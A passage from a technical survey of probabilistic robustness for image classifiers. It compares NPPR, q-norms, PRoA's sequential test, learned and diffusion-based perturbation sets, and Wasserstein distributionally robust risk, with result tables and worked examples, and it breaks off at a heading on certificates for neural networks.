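4. A linear map and bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images smoothly, turn the sample into a perturbation of the full image size.
5. The function γ·tanh(·), with γ for the radius, keeps every color value inside the ℓ∞ ball.
6. Gradient descent adjusts the networks to lower the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival.

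The method fits the distribution in 50 passes over correctly classified training images. Picking one Gaussian gives no usable gradient, so it blends draws from all K Gaussians and gradually sharpens the blend toward a single one. The tester then keeps the distribution fixed, draws perturbations from it for correctly classified test images, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same.

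The distribution can be the same for every image, or it can depend on the true label, the image's features, or both. When it depends on both, the label sets the weights of the Gaussians and the features set their means and covariances.

For ResNet18, a standard image network with a clean accuracy of 87.72% on CIFAR-10, these are the scores at a radius of 16/255:

| Test | Correctly classified images that stay correct |
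|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Laplace noise | 95.13% |
| NPPR, seven Gaussians, label and features | 76.29% |
| PGD, three steps | 3.10% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

The drop from 97% to 76% shows that a random distribution can be much more harmful than independent noise but still far less harmful than a gradient attack. Some of the drop probably comes from the larger size of the noise, because the tanh can push every color value close to the limit, which gives a spread up to 1.73 times that of uniform noise. Some may also come from the smooth enlargement, which makes neighboring pixels change together. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

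The gap is wider on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Four networks score 95.2% to 96.2% under uniform noise but 53.2% to 64.5% under NPPR.

NPPR can also change rankings. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 ranks first of four networks under uniform noise but third under NPPR, where the larger ResNet50 is first with 86.84%. Part of ResNet50's lead comes from a weaker search by the estimator. When the estimator used ResNet18's features to attack ResNet50, the score fell to 80.12%, which was still the highest of the four.

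### How far is the estimate from the minimum?

Any distribution that the search finds gives only an upper bound on NPPR, just as an attack gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Wang and colleagues call NPPR conservative, which is true of its definition, but the estimate is conservative only compared with the fixed noise distributions that give higher scores.

Their own results show that the search does not reach the minimum. These are the scores for ResNet18 with seven Gaussians, from a separate set of runs:

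| Distribution or attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| NPPR, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| NPPR, depends on label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| NPPR, depends on features | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| NPPR, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD, ten steps | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

A distribution that depends on the image's features should score no higher than one that is the same for all images, because it could ignore the features. At 16/255, however, its estimated score is 84.2%, compared with 73.3% for the fixed distribution, so the feature-dependent search missed its minimum by at least 10.9 points. Similarly, the version that uses both the label and the features could ignore the features, but it scores 11.4 points higher than the label-only version. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger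 dependence consistently gives lower scores, but it gave higher scores in both of these comparisons.

Removing the enlargement step and searching directly over full-size perturbations lowers the score from 76.27% to 51.76% for the version that uses both, and from 64.88% to 36.92% for the label-only version. Wang and colleagues left this variant out of their main experiments because it takes much more computation, trains unstably and hardly extends to high-resolution images. In a small experiment with a single Gaussian, the score fell from 50% after 100 training passes to 39% after 300 and 34% after 500, and had not clearly leveled off. The main experiments stop after 50 passes, although they use far more images per pass.

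For a given image, using several Gaussians instead of one has no theoretical advantage. The failure probability of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' failure probabilities, so the most harmful component alone has a failure probability at least as high. A single Gaussian with a free mean and covariance could even shrink onto an adversarial example. Several Gaussians have a theoretical advantage only when different classes must share the same components, as in the label-only version. In that version, going from three Gaussians to seven lowers the score from 69.08% to 64.88%, and going to twelve barely changes it.

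The paper's theory does not guarantee that the computed score is close to the lowest score over 𝓜. Its convergence theorem shows that the gradients become small on average, up to a term for sampling noise, but gradients can also be small far from the lowest score. A second result bounds the error from using Gaussian mixtures by their total variation distance from the distributions in 𝓜, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If 𝓜 contains point masses, this distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because any two probabilities differ by at most 1.

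### Is a free choice of distribution just another attacker?

The obvious objection to NPPR is that it brings back the attacker that probabilistic robustness was meant to leave out. Wang and colleagues prove that this is exactly true when 𝓜 has no limits. The estimator also works much like an attack, since it follows the classifier's gradients and two of its versions use the true label. PRASS, the training method based on EVaR, has the same problem.

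Wang and colleagues reply that NPPR is meant to tell an assessor who expects random perturbations from an unknown distribution "how robust can the model be at least", not to serve as an attack. Considering the worst distribution makes sense for this purpose if the set contains only distributions that the environment might produce. For example, an engineer who knows that a camera has one of ten noise profiles, but not which one, should want the lowest of the ten scores.

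The estimator's set does not come from any environment. As examples of input-dependent perturbations, Wang and colleagues mention noise that grows in dark regions and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. A camera's noise can depend on brightness, but it does not depend on the features that a classifier computes, and it does not vary between dogs and cats in whatever way fools the network. The version that is the same for all images is closest to physical noise, but its distribution is still tuned to one classifier's weaknesses.

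The score stays at 76% instead of falling to 0% mostly because of the enlargement step, the training time and the quality of the optimizer. More computation makes an estimate under a fixed μ more accurate, but it lowers an NPPR estimate, which eventually approaches adversarial accuracy if the search is flexible enough. Two networks with the same NPPR estimate may therefore differ in how hard they are to search rather than in how often they fail.

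The method does not save computation compared with an attack either. Wang and colleagues report that evaluating ResNet18 takes 4 seconds, compared with 30 for AutoAttack, but fitting the distribution takes 69 seconds per pass, or nearly an hour for 50 passes.

NPPR can reveal weaknesses that fixed noise misses. Wang and colleagues argue in their conference slides that fixed-noise scores become uninformative after adversarial training because they are all close to 100%. An adversarially trained ResNet18 scores 99.84% under uniform noise, 95.59% under NPPR and 51.53% under AutoAttack. A score near 100% is still correct if the real noise is uniform. When the real noise is unknown, the lower NPPR score is useful because it shows that some smooth random patterns do more harm, but it is not a lower bound on accuracy. Mild motion blur, which need not stay within the ball, leaves the ordinary ResNet18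 correct on only 73.65% of the images it normally gets right, less than its NPPR of 76.29%.

A tester who knows something about the sensor can build a more meaningful set without training a generator. Suppose measurements show that the noise is independent across pixels and has a spread between about 12 and 18 of the 255 color steps. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, those limits correspond roughly to uniform noise at radius 0.08 and Gaussian noise at radius 0.10. The ordinary network would score between 44% and 76%, and the adversarially trained one between 94.5% and 97.9%. The lower end of each range is an NPPR for a set that the tester can justify, provided the noise is independent across pixels.

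## How are neighborhoods of natural transformations defined and sampled?

The noise distributions compared so far all add a small amount to each color value. Most natural changes do not work this way. Rotating a photograph by five degrees can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object bright, which puts the result far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, although anyone would still recognize the object. A tester can instead describe the neighborhood with a function F that transforms the whole image and a short list of parameters θ, such as an angle or a blur width:

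$$x'=F_\theta(x),\qquad \theta\in\Theta$$

The perturbation set now consists of all images that parameters in Θ produce, and the sampling distribution μ is a distribution over Θ. The failure probability becomes

$$p(x)=\mathbb{P}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[h(F_\theta(x))\neq y\big],$$

and mean PR, ProbAcc, quantiles, CVaR and q-norms carry over without further changes. Additive noise is the special case F_θ(x) = x + θ. Most research has stayed with that case. Of the 15 estimators that Zhao lists, 12 use noise in a norm ball and only two use transformations of images such as rotation.

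### Neighborhoods with one or two parameters

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) defines functions for rotation, translation, scaling, hue, saturation, blur, and brightness combined with contrast. The brightness and contrast function changes every color value x to min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 255), where b controls brightness and c controls contrast. Both parameters may vary by up to 30%.

The choice of parameter can change the failure probability even if the set of images, and therefore the worst case, stays the same. The blur function averages neighboring pixels with Gaussian weights. Its parameter is the variance of those weights, which ranges from 0 to 9, so the standard deviation ranges from 0 to 3 pixels. Suppose a classifier fails whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1 pixel. Its failure probability is 89% if the tester draws the variance uniformly, but 67% if the tester draws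 the standard deviation uniformly.

The range matters too. The PRoA paper gives the hue range as 90 degrees in either direction in its results but as 60 degrees in its appendix, so it's unclear which neighborhood the hue scores describe.

### Why the q-norm gets closer to the maximum

Rice and colleagues applied their q-norm, which moves from the average loss to the maximum as q grows, to a neighborhood with five parameters. They allowed horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, and crops of 0 to 4 pixels in each direction. Because they had no usable gradient for these transformations, they explored the neighborhood with a random walk. These are their 2021 estimates for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

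| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

At q = 1,000, the estimate for the ordinary network reaches 87% of the highest loss found, compared with about 28% for pixel noise (4.991 against 18.142).

The number of dimensions explains most of this difference. Suppose the high losses occupy a tenth of the range of each of the four numerical parameters and only one of the two flip states. A random transformation then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a high loss. By the earlier estimate of π^(1/q), the q-norm is at least about 37% of the maximum at q = 10 and 99% at q = 1,000, whereas the figure at q = 1,000 was 12% in the example with 3,072 color values.

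The comparison is slightly unfair to pixel noise, because its highest loss comes from a separate PGD attack, whereas the highest loss for the transformations comes only from the random walk. A better search might find somewhat higher losses among the transformations. But the walk took about 10,000 steps per image, which is a lot for five parameters, so it probably did not miss much.

Random training examples also cover a small parameter space better than a large one. Training on random transformations lowered the highest loss by 64%, while training on random pixel noise lowered the attack loss by only 22%.

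### PRoA's sequential test

PRoA decides whether an image's failure probability is below a tolerance ρ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 5%. It needs only the network's output probabilities:

1. Compute d, half the lead of the highest output probability over the second highest for the original image.
2. Draw random parameters, transform the image and check whether every output probability has changed by less than d. If so, the label can't have changed, because the leader lost less than half its lead and no rival gained that much.
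3. Update the share of draws that pass this check and the margin of error.
4. Certify the image if the share minus the margin is at least 1 − ρ, and reject it if the share plus the margin is below 1 − ρ. Otherwise draw more, up to a limit.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of draws in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at a favorable moment makes an error more likely. PRoA therefore uses a wider margin that holds for all sample sizes n at once, with β for the allowed probability of error:

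$$w(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\beta)}{n}}$$

This flexibility requires more draws. With β = 10⁻⁴, certifying an image at ρ = 5% takes about 3,800 draws even if none fails. A tester who fixes the sample size in advance needs only about 180 draws without a failure, because 0.95¹⁸⁰ is about 10⁻⁴.

The check in step 2 is also stricter than necessary. If the two highest probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, d is 0.25. A transformation that raises the 0.70 to 0.96 counts as a failure, although the network is now more confident in the same label.

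For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under random draws and under a grid search. The grid search tries regularly spaced parameter values and counts an image as correct only if its predicted label is right for all of them. The adversarially trained network was trained on ℓ2 pixel attacks.

| Transformation | Training | Random draws | Certified at ρ = 5% | Grid search |
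|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° | ordinary | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| | adversarial | 74.5% | 15.4% | 16.5% |
| Translation, up to 30% | ordinary | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| | adversarial | 79.3% | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | ordinary | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| | adversarial | 73.9% | 35.7% | 31.5% |
| Blur, variance up to 9 | ordinary | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
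| | adversarial | 42.9% | 18.8% | 3.7% |

With one or two parameters, a grid search comes close to the true worst case without gradients. For translation, the ordinary network scores 27 points lower under the grid search than under random draws. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* found a comparable gap of 90 points for pixel noise in its 2022 tests. Protection against pixel attacks does not reliably extend to natural transformations, since the adversarially trained network does better than the ordinary one under blur but worse under the other three transformations.

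For rotation, the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy is lower than its grid accuracy, even though a test that allows 5% failures should be easier to pass than one that allows none. The strict check in step 2 and the images that the test left undecided probably explain this.

In the ImageNet cases for which Zhang and colleagues report sample counts, PRoA drew an average of 2,420 to 9,950 samples per image with β = 10⁻¹⁰. Blur required the fewest samples for each of the four networks, probably because PRoA can quickly reject images that clearly fail.

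### Corruptions of pathology images

A single robustness score can hide large differences between transformations. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-50 is larger than ResNet-18 and more accurate on clean images. These are some of their mean PR scores:

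| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus blur | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

ResNet-18 classifies 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its scores range from 40% to 77%. If the study followed the PRBench protocol and scored only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, ResNet-18 would correctly classify about 36% of all images under motion blur.

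The study concludes that models with higher clean accuracy are not consistently more robust. The saturation scores are consistent with this, but they differ by only 0.14 points, while ResNet-50 leads by five or six points under defocus blur and increased brightness.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that blur is harder for these networks than changes in color or appearance. However, they don't report how strong each corruption was, so the motion blur may simply have been stronger than the change in saturation. Their formal definition also still describes additive noise within a norm ball. A hospital would need to know how much blur its own scanners produce before using either score.

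### Learning a transformation from unpaired images

A simple formula can rotate an image but can't cover a street in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write any natural change as G(x, δ), where δ controls its kind and strength. If no formula for G exists, they learn it from two collections of images, such as traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow. No image needs a counterpart in the other collection. The aim is that

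$$G(x,\delta)\sim P_{\text{snow}}\quad\text{when}\quad x\sim P_{\text{sun}}\ \text{ and }\ \delta\sim P_\Delta.$$

The transformed sunny images should have the same distribution as the real snowy ones. Robey and colleagues mostly use MUNIT, an image-translation network that separates an image's content from a code δ for conditions such as weather. In their examples, δ consists of eight numbers, which they draw uniformly between 0 and 1. They developed the method for training, but a tester can draw δ in the same way to estimate a failure probability.

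This condition applies to whole collections, not to individual images. Suppose stop signs and speed-limit signs are equally common in both collections. A function that turns every stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and every speed-limit sign into a snowy stop sign, satisfies the condition perfectly. If stop signs are more common in the snowy collection, G must turn some other signs into stop signs to achieve a perfect match. Separating an image's content from conditions such as snow makes these errors less likely but does not rule them out.

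### A perturbation set learned from pairs

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) avoid this ambiguity by training on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of the same image. For CIFAR-10, they paired each image with 12 copies, corrupted at the highest severity by effects such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 pairs, some held out for validation. They also used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions.

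Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. The encoder takes both x and x̃ and returns a normal distribution q over codes z that could describe the change. The prior network takes only x and returns another normal distribution, with center m(x) and spread s(x). The decoder g takes x and a code and produces a changed image. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x,\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-D\big(q(z\,|\,x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z\,|\,x)\big).$$

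The first term is high when the decoder reproduces x̃ accurately. The second term penalizes the relative entropy between the two distributions, which keeps the codes close to what the prior network predicts from x alone. A tester can then draw a code for an image that has no changed version.

The learned perturbation set is the image of a ball of codes:

$$S(x)=\big\{g\big(m(x)+s(x)\,u,\;x\big):\ \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

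For random testing, u follows a standard normal distribution truncated at length ε. For an attack, PGD searches the ball of radius ε. This radius limits the code, not the change in pixel values. Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest distance, over validation pairs, between the centers of the encoder's and the prior network's distributions, measured in units of s(x). For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, ε was 28.

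### When does the set cover real changes?

Wong and Kolter propose two conditions for a good set S(x). The necessary subset property requires S(x) to contain an image close to every real x̃. The sufficient likelihood property requires the sampling distribution to give real changes a high probability. The second matters more for estimating a failure probability, because a set may contain foggy images that are sampled too rarely for random testing to show their effect.

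They checked both on test images. For the corruptions, the mean squared difference from the real changed image was 0.005 for the best code in the ball and 0.029 for an average random code. The method seems to need few examples of each change. On MNIST digits with rotation, scaling and shifts, a single changed copy per digit gave an error of 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 from unlimited copies.

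They also prove that successful training implies the first property. If the average reconstruction error over the encoder's codes is small, some code near the center of the encoder's distribution must have a small error, since otherwise the average would be higher. If the penalty term is also small, the encoder's distribution is close to the prior network's, so this code is within a limited distance of m(x) and belongs to the ball if ε is large enough.

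The corresponding theorem for random codes is much weaker, because its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the penalty and the radius. By the paper's formula, this factor is above 10¹⁰⁰ for the CIFAR-10 generator, so the measured error of 0.029 is the only useful evidence that random codes resemble real corruptions.

The radius also determines which corruptions a test includes. Wong and Kolter found that a ball of radius 5 contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but not snow, fog, frost or glass blur, so a high score at that radius would not be evidence of robustness to the last four.

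Each code for this generator has 500 entries, so its neighborhood has many more dimensions than a neighborhood of rotations. An ordinarily trained network classified 67.0% of the real corrupted test images correctly, but only 10.1% when PGD searched the ball of radius 10.2. That ball contains only three quarters of the codes of real corruptions.

Neither condition limits what else the set contains. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the first one perfectly. To measure how far the set extends, Wong and Kolter searched for the generated image least like the real one and found a difference of 0.17, compared with 0.005 for the best match. They point out that a large difference is not always a fault, since a digit turned to the left is far from the same digit turned to the right. They also prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small when the purpose is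 to defend against attacks. An oversized set is harder to justify when estimating a failure probability, because every unrealistic image in the sample counts as much as a realistic one.

### Diffusion models

More recent generators start from a text description instead of image pairs. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step. For each ImageNet class and each type of change, such as snow, they train a small addition to the model's weights that moves its output from "class" toward "class in snow". They multiply this addition by a number s to set the strength of the change. They switch the addition off during the first steps of generation to keep the image's layout roughly the same.

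The result is a neighborhood with one continuous parameter. Dünkel and colleagues record each image's failure point s*, the smallest s at which a classifier mislabels it. Unless the classifier recovers at a higher strength, the failure probability is the probability that μ assigns to strengths of s* or more. A user could then compute scores for light and heavy winters from the same measurements.

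Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 types of change, and the ranking of the classifiers depended on both the type and the strength of the change. But these neighborhoods surround generated images, not photographs, and the generator affects the score even before a change such as snow is applied. A standard ResNet-50 classified 68% of unchanged images correctly when the diffusion model worked from plain text prompts, and 74% after they adapted the diffusion model to ImageNet.

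### Does the changed image still deserve its label?

All these scores count a changed label as an error, which is fair only if the image still shows the same thing. The PRoA paper assumes that its transformations never change the label a person would give. Its strongest blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, which may well make some objects unrecognizable. The ordinary network's accuracy of 18.1% under random blur could therefore partly reflect images that nobody could classify. A person can check the assumption for a one-parameter transformation by looking at the images at both ends of its range, but can't do the same for a 500-dimensional ball.

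Dünkel and colleagues use an automatic filter to remove generated images that no longer show their class. The filter combines four similarity scores, two comparing the image with a text description and two comparing it with the unchanged image, and discards an image if at least two scores flag it. None of the networks that compute these scores were trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk that the filter shares the weaknesses of the classifiers being tested. On images that people had labeled, the filter removed 88% of the invalid ones and wrongly removed 12% of the valid ones. An older filter based only on text removed 90% of the invalid images but also 36% of the valid ones. Because it discarded many difficult but valid images, it made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

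Even the better filter limits how small a failure probability a tester can measure. Suppose 10% of the images at some strength no longer show their labeled class. The filter passes 12% of these and 88% of the valid images, so about 1.5% of the remaining images are still invalid. A perfect classifier could then appear to fail on about 1.5% of the images, and the tester could not tell whether it meets a tolerance of 1%. Drawing more samples would not help, because the same share of the new images would have wrong labels.

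## Does Wasserstein distributionally robust risk lie between the average and the worst case?

The measures so far give each input its own neighborhood and then average over the test set, while Wasserstein risk gives one neighborhood to the whole data distribution. An adversary may replace the distribution with any other in that neighborhood, and the risk is the highest expected loss the adversary can reach. The tester needs no sampling distribution μ. At the same radius, Wasserstein risk is at least as high as the worst case and often much higher, so it is not a compromise between the average and the worst case.

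### How far apart are two distributions?

A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan π states how much probability moves from each point z to each point z′. With d for the distance between two points, the Wasserstein distance of order r between distributions P and Q is

$$W_r(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^r\big]\Big)^{1/r}.$$

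Suppose P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while Q puts half at 1 and half at 2. One plan shifts everything by 1. Another leaves the half at 1 in place and moves the half at 0 to 2. Both have a mean distance of 1, so they are equally good at order 1. At order 2, the first plan gives 1 and the second gives √2, because squaring gives long moves more weight.

EVaR limits the adversary by relative entropy, which would rule out every altered image because a test set gives such images probability zero. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the advantage of Wasserstein distances as their ability to compare distributions that share no points.

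The Wasserstein risk at radius ε is

$$R_r(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\;W_r(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big].$$

In classification, the cost of changing a label is usually infinite, so the adversary can move only the image.

### A price on distance

Searching over all distributions looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form that treats each input separately:

$$R_r(\varepsilon)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^r+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda\,d(x',x)^r\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

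The adversary moves each input to wherever the loss minus λdʳ is highest. The right-hand side is never less than the left-hand side. An allowed plan has a mean dʳ of at most εʳ, so adding λ times the difference between εʳ and that mean cannot reduce the plan's expected loss. Letting every input move to its best destination cannot reduce the result either. The harder half of the proof shows that the best λ gives equality.

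*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces the limit on distance with a penalty whose weight λ is fixed in advance. It mostly uses the squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to order 2, so its radius is the square of the one used here. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

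For any fixed λ, the expression in braces certifies an upper bound on the risk at every radius ε. The bound is exact at the radius that the moved points reach, which at order 2 is the root mean square of the distances they move. This holds for a given test set without further conditions. To extend the certificate to new data, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term, which they admit may be too large for security-critical uses.

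Requiring smoothness limits the choice of activation function. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, and recommend smooth activations instead. In their MNIST experiment with a smooth network, the loss minus the penalty for perturbing the input had a single peak for 98% of the training images.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, object that a penalty for moving inputs high enough to guarantee a single peak keeps the adversary close to the original inputs, so the risk approaches the clean risk. If the penalty is low enough to allow a strong adversary, gradient ascent may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The computed value is then too small, and the certificate is no longer an upper bound.

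One of their examples shows how large this error can be. Two points lie between a low peak and a high peak of the loss, and gradient ascent moves one point to each peak. By direct calculation, the mean loss minus the penalty for moving the points is then about 259. Swapping the two destinations shortens the moves and raises this value to about 272, while moving both points to the high peak raises it to about 405.

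Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that in an optimal solution, no exchange of destinations can reduce the total squared distance. They use this property to design better searches. In the example, the property rules out the first solution but not the second, so a search whose solution has it can still miss most of the risk.

### The infinite order is the worst case

As r grows, the distance depends more on the longest move, and at r = ∞ it equals the length of the longest move in the best plan. If the distance is limited to ε, the adversary can then move every input by up to ε, so the risk is the adversarial risk R_worst. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains a proof, and Pydi and Jog (2022) work out the equivalence rigorously in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

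For finite orders, only an average has to stay within the limit. If every move is at most ε long, the average is too, so a finite-order adversary can do everything the infinite-order one can. More generally, Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that the risk never rises as the order increases:

$$R_1(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;R_2(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;R_\infty(\varepsilon)=R_{\text{worst}}.$$

Under adversarial risk, the adversary can perturb each input by up to ε, and this allowance is unused wherever it is too small to cause an error. Under Wasserstein distributionally robust risk of order 1, the adversary can transfer unused allowance from one input to another.

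### Three points with a shared budget

Suppose a classifier correctly labels three equally likely points at distances 0.1, 1 and 1 from the decision boundary. The radius is 0.05, and a point that reaches the boundary counts as an error. No point can reach the boundary by moving at most 0.05, so the error is 0% under both adversarial perturbations and random noise of at most that size.

At order 1, the mean distance moved can be at most 0.05. Moving the first point to the boundary uses 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The remaining 0.017 is enough to move 5% of the second point's probability a distance of 1. The Wasserstein error is therefore 1/3 + 0.05/3, or 35%. The dual form gives the same value at λ = 1, 0.05 + (0.9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.35.

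Higher orders make the longer moves more expensive:

| Order r | Wasserstein error at radius 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| ∞ | 0% |

For the 0-1 loss, the order-1 adversary moves inputs across the decision boundary, starting with the nearest, until the budget ε runs out. The order-1 error is the share s of the probability for which s times the mean distance to the boundary of the nearest share s equals ε. In the example, the nearest 35% of the probability has a mean distance of about 0.143, and 0.35 × 0.143 ≈ 0.05, so the error is 35% at ε = 0.05.

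Adversarial error is the fraction of inputs that lie within ε of the boundary, whereas order-1 Wasserstein error depends on how far the inputs are from it. For example, if the distances of all inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, the adversarial error is 50%. But the mean distance is ε, so an order-1 adversary limited to an average movement of ε can move every input to the boundary, and the Wasserstein error is 100%.

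Because the budget is shared, a small radius also doesn't ensure that every allowed change preserves the true label, which is the usual reason for choosing one. In the three-point example, part of the second point moves 20 times as far as the radius. Suppose a classifier is always right and every image lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest image with a different true label. At ε = 0.05, its order-1 error is still 5%, because the adversary can move 5% of the images a distance of 1 while the formula keeps their old labels. A tester who reads Wasserstein error as a rate of mistakes would wrongly count these correct classifications as mistakes.

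### What changes with the radius and the order

Wasserstein risk interpolates between different endpoints. At ε = 0, or with an infinite penalty on moving inputs, the adversary cannot move anything, so the risk equals the clean risk. With zero penalty, the adversary moves every input to wherever in the input space its loss is highest. In the three-point example, the order-1 error rises from 0% to 33% as ε grows to 0.033, then more slowly to 100% at ε = 0.7. The adversarial error stays at 0% until ε = 0.1, then jumps to 33%, and reaches 100% at ε = 1.

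Some smaller Wasserstein radius therefore usually matches a given adversarial error, but that radius differs between classifiers. In the example, an order-1 radius of 0.033 matches the adversarial error at 0.1. If all three points were at a distance of 0.1, the matching radius would be 0.1.

The order r does something else. For a smooth loss and a small radius, the standard approximation that Chu describes is

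$$R_r(\varepsilon)\approx R_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|^s\big]\Big)^{1/s},\qquad \frac1r+\frac1s=1.$$

Suppose the gradients at three inputs have lengths 1, 1 and 10. At order ∞, s is 1 and the risk rises by ε times their mean, or 4ε. At order 2, it rises by ε times their root mean square, about 5.8ε, and as the order approaches 1, the increase approaches 10ε. This resembles the q-norm, but the q-norm gives more weight to the worst perturbations of one input, whereas a low Wasserstein order gives more weight to the most vulnerable inputs. No choice of r makes the measure depend on how common the harmful perturbations around an input are.

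The approximation can fail at order 1 even for a tiny radius, because the adversary can move a small share of the probability a long way. In the three-point example, the 0-1 loss is flat around every point, so all three gradients are zero, but the order-1 error grows ten times as fast as ε from the start.

### Entropy brings back a sampling distribution

The worst distribution in the three-point example has four points, because the second point splits in two. In general, with n test inputs, a worst distribution needs at most n + 1 points. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that such a distribution is implausible when the real data are continuous. They replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds κ times a relative entropy to the transport cost. This term penalizes plans that concentrate probability on a few destinations.

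For the squared Euclidean distance, the dual form becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\bar\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\lambda\kappa\,\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu_x}\big[e^{\ell(x',y)/(\lambda\kappa)}\big]\Big]\Big\}.$$

This formula replaces the search for the worst x′ with an average over μ_x, a Gaussian distribution centered on x with variance κ/2 in every input value. The term in square brackets is the tilted loss with tilt 1/(λκ), and ε̄ is the budget left after spreading the probability out in this way.

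Wang and colleagues also show that, in this version, the adversary may replace each input's μ_x with another distribution, as long as the relative entropy between the two, averaged over all inputs, is at most ε̄/κ. With a single input, this is EVaR with ln(1/ρ) = ε̄/κ. With many inputs, they again share one budget.

For example, suppose one input has the losses of the running example (0.1, 1 and 10) and another has a constant loss of 0.1. With separate budgets of ln 20 each, the first has an EVaR of 5.39 and the second has an EVaR of 0.1, so the mean is about 2.7. With a shared budget, the adversary uses the whole budget on the first input, and the mean rises to about 4.6.

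When ε̄ is zero, the Sinkhorn risk is the average loss under Gaussian noise. As ε̄ grows, the risk is not bounded by the adversarial risk for a fixed radius, because Gaussian noise can reach any image. As κ goes to zero, the dual objective approaches the Wasserstein one.

Wang and colleagues present the Sinkhorn version as easier to compute because it needs no maximization over x′. For an image classifier, however, the sampling that replaces this maximization is also difficult. When λκ is small, random draws from the Gaussian usually give too low an estimate, just as plain sampling does for a q-norm with a large q.

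Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) built a version that does lie between the average and the worst case. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, they use the infinite-order Wasserstein distance, so no input may move farther than ε. They take uniform noise in the ball as μ_x and penalize the adversary by η times the divergence between its chosen distribution and μ_x. Their 2021 theorem does not cover this case because it requires finite transport costs, and the transport cost of moving an input beyond ε is infinite here.

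If the divergence is relative entropy, the risk of each input is the tilted loss with t = 1/η, so lowering η moves the risk from the noise average toward the adversarial risk. If the penalty is zero up to a fixed density ratio and infinite beyond it, the risk is CVaR, and changing η has no effect. The framework therefore recovers two earlier measures rather than adding a new one, and it depends on μ as much as they do.

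### Certificates for neural networks

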